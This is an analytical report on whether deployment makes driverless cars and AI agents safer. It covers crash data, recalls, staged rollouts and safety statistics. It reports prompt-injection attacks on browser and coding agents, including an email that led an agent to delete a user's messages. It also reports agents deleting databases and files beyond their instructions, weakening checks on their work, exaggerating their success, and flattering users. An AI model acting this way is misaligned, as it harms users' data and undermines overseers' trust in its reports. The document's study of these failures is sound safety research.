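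### Closed lanes and police officers

Waymo issued two more recalls, reported on 30 November 2026. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The first concerns cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. One car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake a line of police vehicles that was deliberately slowing traffic.

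California's motor vehicle department called these incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country, which is its remedy for now because it does not yet trust the cars around closed lanes. The second recall concerns cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, and Waymo has no remedy for that yet.

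Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents, but its published crash rates cover only surface streets and would not have included them. A fleet can therefore have a steady crash rate while it keeps having new kinds of problems. The freeway case also shows the benefit of reversible adoption. Waymo could withdraw from freeways almost at once, much as Gans's planner does after a warning, although it did so only after 11 incidents.

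### Tesla's paying testers

Drivers who buy Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) are early adopters who pay for the system they are testing, and together they drive far more miles than any robotaxi fleet. Their crash record reflects the combined performance of the software and the driver supervising it. IIHS warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that monitoring such systems is tiring and that many drivers trust them too much. Drivers could become less attentive as the software improves, so the crash rate might not fall.

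Tesla's executives have claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, Reuters found that the company had counted only airbag crashes for Tesla but all crashes, including minor ones, for human drivers. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have roughly 4.1 police-reported crashes and 1.6 airbag crashes per million miles, so this method would make one of two equally safe groups of drivers look about 2.5 times safer than the other. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the much older American fleet.

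In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. A Tesla manager had also told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives. That figure came from American data and assumed that Teslas using FSD replaced all other vehicles.

Tesla's crash reports do not show whether road use has made its cars safer either, because a count of crashes does not measure risk without the number of miles driven. The company reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total, up from 135 in March (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*), but its customers were probably using the systems more each month. Four of the July crashes killed seven people. In one, in Maryland, a Tesla turned left across the path of a motorcycle, killing both people on it and a passenger in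 the car.

Tesla publishes mileage for FSD, but the mix of roads keeps changing. City streets rose from 36 percent of FSD miles in its November 2025 report to 42 percent in October 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotaxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of the company. If FSD crashed three times per million miles in cities and once on highways, the change in mix alone would raise the average from 1.72 to 1.84 crashes per million miles, or 7 percent. The software could also improve while the average stayed flat.

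That effect is too small to explain the whole increase in crashes. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla's driver-assistance crashes in which an airbag deployed rose to 950, about 2.7 times the number a year earlier. Most of the increase must come from more driving or a higher risk per mile. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles and that Tesla's own reports show driver assistance becoming less safe. The crash total covers both FSD and Tesla's older system, Autopilot, so outsiders cannot compare it precisely with FSD mileage.

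Tesla's robotaxis offer a limited test of whether supervised miles prepare a system to drive alone. Tesla began removing the safety monitors from these cars in January 2026, and the driverless fleet covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. It had 24 crashes, and the monthly count rose from three between May and July to nine in August, then fell to six in September. These numbers are small and include minor bumps, so they do not show that the cars are worse than human drivers, but they suggest that long experience with supervised driving has not eliminated problems in driverless operation.

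On 3 September Tesla also put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened a query the same day into how Tesla had certified the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

### What the redactions hide

Tesla files about 85 percent of the industry's driver-assistance crash reports. In nearly all of them, it withholds the narrative, the software version and the system's approved operating area, as it did for the Illinois crash. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla has blacked out the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

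Without the software version, outsiders cannot compare crashes before and after an update, the comparison that raised doubts about Waymo's school-bus repair. Without the operating area, they cannot tell whether drivers are using the system where it was never meant to work, and without the narrative, they cannot tell who hit whom. Teoh et al. and Jang both relied on narratives, but even the driverless companies redact parts of most of them.

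An unredacted narrative is still the company's own account. Jang used an AI model to determine from the narratives which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven of them. In five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, a remote human operator was driving, yet Tesla reported its own system as engaged each time. Two of the reports mentioned the operator only in the narrative. Anyone using only the coded fields would have blamed the software for the operator's mistakes.

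Tesla's argument that these details are confidential has some merit, because a company has less reason to invest in experience that its competitors can use for free. But other people are also harmed as Tesla gains that experience, including the couple killed on the motorcycle in Maryland. The public version of the report on their deaths contains almost nothing that would help other companies prevent similar ones.

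NHTSA receives the unredacted reports, so it can learn from them even if competitors cannot, but its database is not designed for that purpose. Teoh and colleagues spent much of their effort removing duplicate records and non-crashes, and consider their method unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting entire narratives and to require them to report their mileage by month, place and type of operation. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for this kind of study, so the public evidence on driverless safety is largely about Waymo.

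### What a software repair reaches

Waymo had updated all the affected cars before it filed its school-bus recall. Once such a repair works, it protects pedestrians near every car in the fleet at once, including in cities where the fault had never appeared.

But a repair corrects only the fault that engineers have recognised, and the school-bus incidents suggest that they can misjudge how far it extends. A car that waits correctly for one kind of stopped vehicle may still misread another. Companies can send out new software quickly, but if a fault is rare, checking the repair on the road may take more miles than a company drives between updates. As Koopman and Widen warned, a flawed update also reaches the whole fleet.

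Companies learn far less from each other's driving than from their own. Waymo and Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors owned, ran cars in San Francisco at the same time. Chen and Shladover (2024) found in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that Waymo's crash rate there was below the human benchmark and Cruise's was well above it. Each company had driven about a million miles or less without a person at the wheel, so the rates are uncertain, but such a wide gap suggests that Waymo's experience did little to make Cruise's cars safer.

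The damage from a bad crash spreads more readily. Teoh and colleagues note that one crash was enough to end Uber's driverless programme and another to end Cruise's, and that the two crashes reduced public confidence in driverless cars generally, including those of other companies.

Recall notices are the main exception, because they publicly describe what went wrong. A competitor that reads Waymo's notices can add school buses, closed lanes and police officers to its own tests before its cars meet them on the road. It still has to work out its own fix, since Waymo does not share its code.

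## Whether use has made AI agents safer

Researchers can debate Waymo's crash rate because NHTSA requires the company to report its crashes and the company chooses to publish its mileage. No similar rule requires companies to report when their AI agents delete a database or pay the wrong person, and outsiders rarely know how much people use an agent. Agents also change, since their makers may replace the underlying model several times a year.

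### Counting failures without a denominator

Makers know how much people use their agents. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed a sample of June 2026 traffic on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, covering 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions, or at least 400,000 sessions a day. By the 3/r rule, a maker needs about 300,000 sessions without a failure to rule out a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, so the maker of a product this size could test a repair within a day. The difficulty is recognising a failure, because a log can show that the agent deleted a folder without showing whether the user wanted it deleted.

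Adopters often can't do the calculation themselves. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 12 of the 30 agents it covers either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach their limit.

Incident lists fill some of the gap, but they mostly collect what reaches the press or social media, so they favour victims with an audience. The Replit and PocketOS deletions became known because an investor and a founder posted about them, whereas an office worker who loses a folder has little reason to tell anyone. Incident counts can also lack a measure of use. Danilchenko counts four database deletions in ten months but doesn't give the number of sessions, so a rising count might only reflect growing use.

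A coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed a scheme called SAFE, in which companies would preserve evidence of agent incidents, notify the people affected and publish anonymous findings. TinyFish's *Adoption Rate Is a Dashboard Metric* compares SAFE with the American scheme for reporting aviation safety problems. The aviation scheme has received more than a million reports because NASA holds them, removes the names and can offer immunity from enforcement to people who report. SAFE offers no such protection, so a victim's lawyer could demand the evidence a company had preserved. As with liability, firms might respond by recording less.

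### What real sessions show

The best public data come from programmers who agreed to share their logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects. In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote virtually all of the code that the programmer kept, which is called vibe coding. Vibe coding's share of sessions rose from under 20 percent in February to over 50 percent in recent months.

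The researchers ran a security scanner on the code before and after each change:

| Who wrote the code | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| The programmer | 0.12 |
| Programmer and agent together | 0.15 |
| The agent, almost entirely | 0.47 |

The scanner looks for unsafe patterns, not actual break-ins, and people may use vibe coding for different kinds of projects. If the difference is real, though, the programmer saves effort while some of the risk passes to whoever later uses the software.

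*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat. It looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work without permission, for example by merging unreviewed code into a project. An AI judge found severe cases of weakened checks in 1.9 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and severe cases of exaggerated success in 1.8 percent. "Severe" includes blatant misconduct that did no damage. If sessions are independent, a programmer who runs 50 of them has about a 62 percent chance of at least one severe case of weakened checks.

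These figures provide a baseline but do not show a trend. The researchers warn against comparing models because each model's sessions came from a different, non-random part of the data. A larger sample would not solve this. About 2,400 sessions per model would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the 1.9 percent rate, but only if both models had similar users and tasks. People who rush to try the newest model may well give it harder tasks.

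Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is biased toward early adopters and may omit sessions that people abandoned. They gave sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Adding 10 percent more sessions, all abandoned and scored zero, would lower the average to 66.

### What users learn

As people use an agent more, they learn how to work with it and may check it less. In the period Anthropic studied for its February 2026 report, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked permission for each action unless the user changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work an agent does between two messages from the user), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concluded that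 experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

That may be true of programmers' ordinary corrections, but it is less reassuring about serious accidents. The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32 percent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical details or a correction. Another 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to stop it.

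The study also does not show that individual users came to trust the agent more. It covered people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start.

Agents that firms build into their own operations may get closer supervision. A 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, cited by Anthropic, found that such agents tend to be simple and supervised by people. In Anthropic's data from firms that build on its models, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

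By August 2026 Anthropic had stronger evidence that asking users for permission works badly. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of requests. Anthropic then paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

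Fatigue explains little of the danger. Testers let through about 83 percent of dangerous commands when fresh and 95 percent when tired, so fatigue increases the number that get through by only about 14 percent. Halving the number of dangerous commands an agent attempts would do much more good than keeping its user alert.

Anthropic's answer is an automated reviewer called auto mode, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans in August. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that it is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that it still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

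Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, and the rates among all sessions may differ from those among flagged ones.

### Whether the same failures come back

Makers can learn from a failure by repairing the agent. Two database deletions are evidence of how well this works. In 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database after being told to change nothing. Nine months later, in 2026, the agent at PocketOS also deleted one, using a credential with broader permissions than its owner knew.

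OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. By 20 July, *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) listed several developers who had lost data to it. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, reported losing nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a live database when the agent ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for.

OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted user files, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The agent tried to reuse $HOME, the setting that stores the location of a user's personal folder, for a temporary folder, and then erased the personal folder by mistake.

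OpenAI had already covered this type of failure in the safety document for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which had a section on avoiding actions that destroy data. The company had also given earlier models extra instructions to be careful. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the new model to avoid overwriting data without those instructions, while giving it more independence. In tests, the largest version of GPT-5.6 did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites. GPT-5.6 was also more inclined to go beyond what the user intended, though OpenAI described the rates as low. Outsiders can't tell whether dropping the instructions contributed to the deletions.

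OpenAI then told its coding agent not to reuse system settings, strengthened its checks on risky deletion commands and added safety training, according to *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models*. In OpenAI's own tests, its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions. This suggests that OpenAI applied lessons from the incident to the new model, though the tests don't measure how often it deletes files in real use.

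The Replit, PocketOS and Shumer failures had different causes, so fixing the cause of one would not have prevented the others. Some precautions work whatever the cause. Every deletion by GPT-5.6 that Vaughan found happened when the agent had full access to the computer, rather than running in a restricted environment or having to ask for approval. Railway lets customers undo deletions for 48 hours, whichever model made the mistake.

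### What carries over to the next model

The clearest measured improvement across models is in resistance to prompt injection, where someone plants text in a web page, email or file that makes an agent act against its user's wishes. In its system card, OpenAI gave successive models a score between 0 and 1 for resisting known attacks of this kind:

| Model | Attacks through connected services | Attacks through search and other tools |
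|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The scores measure resistance to attacks OpenAI already knew about, but real attackers can invent new ones. They also do not show how much of the improvement came from use, because OpenAI also learns in the lab by training an automated attacker to look for weaknesses.

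Anthropic improved auto mode in much the same way. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12 percent to 7 percent.

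OpenAI also uses past conversations with one model to test the next. It has GPT-5.6 write a new final reply to ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, then counts how many of the new replies break OpenAI's rules. When OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.5 itself, the typical estimate was within a factor of about 1.2 of the real rate. However, the method does not cover actions such as deleting files, whose effects depend on the computer. OpenAI has also changed the method too much to fairly compare its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

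Adopters face the same question about their own experience. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, which earlier explained why a firm might delay full deployment, separates what a firm learns by deploying an AI system fully from what it learns in a pilot. In Tewari's model, a firm's gain in each period is

gain = A × (the firm's skill at using AI) × (the quality of the AI)

where A is the importance of the task. Learning raises the firm's skill, so it is worth more when the firm can combine it with better AI. If a fully deployed system captures a share c of later progress in AI, each unit of skill learned from it is worth

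δA × [today's quality + c × (expected future quality − today's quality)]

where δ is the discount factor. A pilot leaves the firm free to adopt the better AI later, but its lessons pay off only if the firm then finds deployment worthwhile.

In Tewari's example, A is 1, δ is 0.95, today's quality is 1 and expected future quality is 1.8. The firm gains 0.2 units of skill from full deployment and 0.4 from a pilot, which costs 0.12. The table adds a case that he does not calculate, in which half of what the firm learns from the pilot is useless with the next model.

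| Choice | Skill that carries over | Value of that skill | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy a system that captures 20% of later progress | 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Deploy a system that captures 80% of later progress | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Run a pilot whose lessons all carry over | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Run a pilot whose lessons half carry over | 0.2 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

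If a firm loses half of its pilot's lessons, their value falls by almost three quarters, because deployment is worthwhile for a less skilled firm in fewer possible futures. Waiting is then better than running a pilot. Tewari's numbers are invented, and he concedes that full deployment may teach a firm more than a pilot because it exposes the firm to real working conditions.

He recommends pilots that teach lessons that will still apply to a new model, such as how to measure the quality of the work and which exceptions need a person's judgement. A programmer's feel for when a particular model makes mistakes is much less likely to last. Someone who had learned to trust GPT-5.5 with full access to a computer, for example, could not have known from that experience that GPT-5.6 would go beyond its instructions more often.

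### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. They measured length by how long a task would take a skilled person, and most of the tasks were in software. Anthropic's data on how users supervise Claude Code end in early 2026. At this pace, by November agents could complete tasks about seven times as long as when those data end.

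The trend seems solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3.

Evidence about everyday use probably stays relevant longer, since people give agents much shorter jobs than the agents could handle. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the median turn in Claude Code took about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. In Anthropic's study, the one-in-a-thousand threshold was over 45 minutes in January. Makers know least about long unattended runs, where an agent has the most time to do damage before anyone looks.

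### The case for frequent releases

As with driverless cars, frequent updates let a maker send repairs to everyone quickly. Within days of the first public complaints about GPT-5.6, OpenAI was adding safeguards. Anthropic announced on 7 August that auto mode would become the default, and began the change a week later. The change did not reach every user at once, though, because people who had chosen their own settings kept them, and large companies at first had to turn auto mode on themselves.

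New models can spread faults just as quickly, so the benefit depends on how soon the maker notices them. Suppose people run 400,000 sessions a day with an agent. Each new model has one fault that harms one session in 100,000, or four a day. A maker that releases four models a year and repairs each fault within ten days will harm at most 160 sessions a year. A maker that releases one model and never repairs its fault will harm 1,460. But if the first maker doesn't notice its faults, and each new model replaces the old fault with another, it will also harm 1,460.

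Users notice a deleted home folder almost immediately, but a security hole in code an agent wrote can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Fixing the agent does not fix the code it has already written.

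## What staged rollouts have caught and missed

A staged rollout limits how many people a fault can reach before the maker notices it. How well this works depends partly on the size of the first stage and partly on what the maker measures there.

### What a small first stage can detect

Suppose a maker gives an AI agent to 1,000 people, who each run 30 sessions in a month. If none of the 30,000 sessions goes wrong, the maker can use the 3/r rule to exclude failures that occur more often than about once in 10,000 sessions, but not rarer ones.

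That is the best case. It assumes that every session is an independent test, but some faults depend on the person, such as one that affects only people with an unusual computer set-up or a history of delusions. The pilot tests for these only 1,000 times, once per user, so a clean result rules out only faults that affect more than about 1 person in 330. Users also don't report every failure. If they report one in ten, a month without complaints rules out only failures more common than 1 in 1,000 sessions.

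| People in the stage | Sessions in a month | Failures ruled out if commoner than | The same, if users report one failure in ten | Faults tied to the person ruled out if commoner than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 sessions | 1 in 100 | 1 in 33 people |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1 million | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 330,000 |

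Even so, releasing a system in stages can save many people from harm. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has a 26 percent chance of appearing among the first 1,000 users. If it doesn't, it has a 95 percent chance of appearing in a second stage of 10,000 users, where it would cause about three failures. If the maker went straight to a million users, the fault would cause about 300 failures in the first month.

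Even with a million users, a month-long pilot would miss harms that take longer than a month to appear, which may include emotional dependence and loss of skill. Extending a small pilot would not reveal the harms described earlier that appear only at scale.

Attackers can also wait until an agent has enough users to make an attack profitable. Suppose a prompt injection attack on a browsing agent costs $20,000 to prepare, works on 1 percent of users and earns $100 from each victim. The attacker can expect $1 per user, so the attack is profitable only once the agent has more than 20,000 users. It would not occur in a pilot of 1,000 people, however weak the agent's defences, but would earn $3 million at 3 million users. Makers therefore have to hire their own attackers during a pilot.

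### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025, Anthropic began a staged rollout of an agent that reads pages, clicks links and fills in forms in the user's own browser, starting with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes tests on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Without safeguards, 23.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. New safeguards stopped that attack and cut the overall success rate to 11.2 percent.

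An agent that falls for one in nine deliberate attacks is far from safe, and Anthropic also limited exposure by blocking financial sites, asking users to confirm risky actions and looking for testers without safety-critical or sensitive set-ups. It said it wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release but gave no figure.

| Date | Who could use it | Test | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards |
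|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 prepared cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Automated attacker that adapts | 8.0% (Opus 4.5) | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) |
| August 2026 | Every paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 3.8% (Opus 5) | 0% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Fable 5) |

The rows come from different tests, so the fall in the last column is not a clean measure of progress. Comparing systems on the same test is fairer. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that on the 2026 test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 let through 16.7 percent of attacks. That is about twelve times the 1.4 percent Anthropic had measured when it opened the agent to all Max subscribers. The newer models and safeguards are much better, but the earlier decision to expand rested on a test that made the defences look stronger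 than they were.

Anthropic acknowledged in November 2025 that even a 1 percent attack success rate was a meaningful risk. The success rate for a single attempt also understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 was tested operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, but if each scenario counts as one independent trial, that result rules out only success rates above about 2.3 percent.

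The pilot and the wider test both missed at least one serious flaw. On 26 December 2025, the security company Koi told Anthropic that any website could send the agent instructions as though the user had typed them. The flaw was in the browser extension and another company's component, so tests of how well the model resists suspicious text would not have found it. Anthropic fixed the extension within three weeks, but people with older versions stayed exposed until the other company fixed its component in February, eight weeks after the report. The extension had more than 3 million users by the time Koi published its account. Researchers bypassed a partial fix for a later flaw within a day, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, but both flaws are now closed.

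Anthropic made good use of the time between stages by adding successful attacks, including some found by monitoring real use, to the examples it trains new models on. It does not say how many came from users and how many from its own testers. In August 2026 it also began letting the agent act in the browser without asking for approval each time. Giving an agent more users and more freedom at the same time makes it harder to tell which caused any new problem.

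### A trial that measured approval

Before updating GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test. It gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version. The results were good, as were those of most of its laboratory tests, and OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model turned out to flatter people, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

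OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The trial failed because it measured nearly the same thing that had caused the problem. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. It then judged the result partly by the same kind of ratings. A company needs about 6,000 ratings from each group to detect a rise in approval from 80 to 82 percent with 80 percent power. A test ten times as large would have made OpenAI surer that people liked the update, but would not have shown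 that they liked being flattered.

Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand warned that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery and no rule for what to do when its testers disagreed with its measurements, so it made a judgment call and relied on the measurements. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to add an optional early testing stage for users who want to give feedback.

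Outsiders can't easily check a promise like this, because OpenAI still decides what counts as a problem. For example, it released GPT-5.6 despite the weaker test results on overwriting data described earlier.

The rollout gave no protection because OpenAI moved from a small trial to all users in about a day, but needed about three days to recognise the fault. If it had stopped at 1 percent of users over the weekend, it would probably have received the same complaints while exposing about 5 million people instead of 500 million. It could restore the old model quickly, but it could not undo anything people had done on the new model's advice.

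### Defenders first

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a voluntary beta test, but its main purpose was to get security flaws in software fixed, not to find out whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic already considered Claude Mythos Preview dangerous because it was so good at finding and exploiting these flaws. In April 2026 the company gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The project's success therefore depends on how many flaws people fix before then.

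Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's condition that month for a general release was "far stronger safeguards", but it did not give a figure for this. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations to the project, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October it offered vetted security teams three levels of access to its models, with progressively fewer restrictions. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test in which the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks at the most restricted level and none at the next.

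Limiting the first stage of a rollout to selected users protects the public only if the developer can enforce the limit. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum reached the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

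Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. Anthropic scans open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain, and publishes a running count. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the count from May:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
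| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The November figures come from Anthropic (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a bleaker count by the security company VulnCheck, with 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Both counts use Anthropic's data. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. It also notes that VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on security flaws.

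Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers patched about three flaws a day between May and November, while Anthropic reported about 21. At the maintainers' pace, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. If the same share of all the unchecked reports were wrong, clearing the backlog would still take more than two years.

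Partners that own the code they scan seem to do better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In a survey of only some of the partners, respondents counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but outsiders cannot see how many the partners have repaired.

Much of the work falls on maintainers who did not ask for it. Several told Anthropic in May that they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down. In October it began letting projects request scans, so the burden is at least a choice for those that do. Maintainers also have to decide which reports to read first, and the model's ratings help little. In the September ledger, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

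VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that attackers have exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and cites this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. The number would also be low if the programme had succeeded in warning defenders first, so it is weak evidence either way. A better test will come when models this capable are widely available, and the flaws still unpatched then will count against the project. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, instead of the usual 90 days. Maintainers would presumably have less time to fix them before the details become public.

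### Supervision that loosens with the patient count

Utah's pilot of AI prescribing, which began on 5 October 2026, has stages set in advance. An AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample.

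The first stage is well designed because it produces evidence at almost no risk to patients. Each time the physician overrules the AI, the company learns of a mistake that never reached a patient. But 100 patients is a small sample. If the physician finds no errors among them, the 3/r rule excludes only error rates above 3 percent. After 500 patients without an error, it excludes rates above 0.6 percent. A dangerous mistake that affects one patient in 2,000 has only a 22 percent chance of occurring among the first 500.

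The weekly sample may take a long time to find a rare error. If a physician checked 50 prescriptions a week, a mistake in one of every 2,000 would turn up after 40 weeks on average. The state also limits the possible damage by restricting the AI to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. That restriction seems to protect against rare errors better than the patient counts do, but it would not prevent every slow harm. If the list includes antibiotic creams, for example, careless prescribing could add to bacterial resistance, which reviews of individual patients would not show.

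Reviewers also have to keep paying attention. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Similarly, a physician who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may not read the next one closely. A regulator could test this by inserting a few plainly wrong prescriptions and counting how many the physician rejects.

### Cruise and California's permits

California approved driverless taxis in steps. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. In October 2020 the DMV gave Cruise a permit to test without a driver. In June 2022 the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides with up to 30 cars, at night, in part of San Francisco and at no more than 30 miles per hour.

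On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to offer paid rides throughout the city at all hours. Cruise was then running about 100 cars by day and 300 at night. The fire department had logged dozens of cases of driverless cars obstructing its crews, and the city had asked for slower expansion and more data. The state had not set a crash rate that would delay the next permit. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

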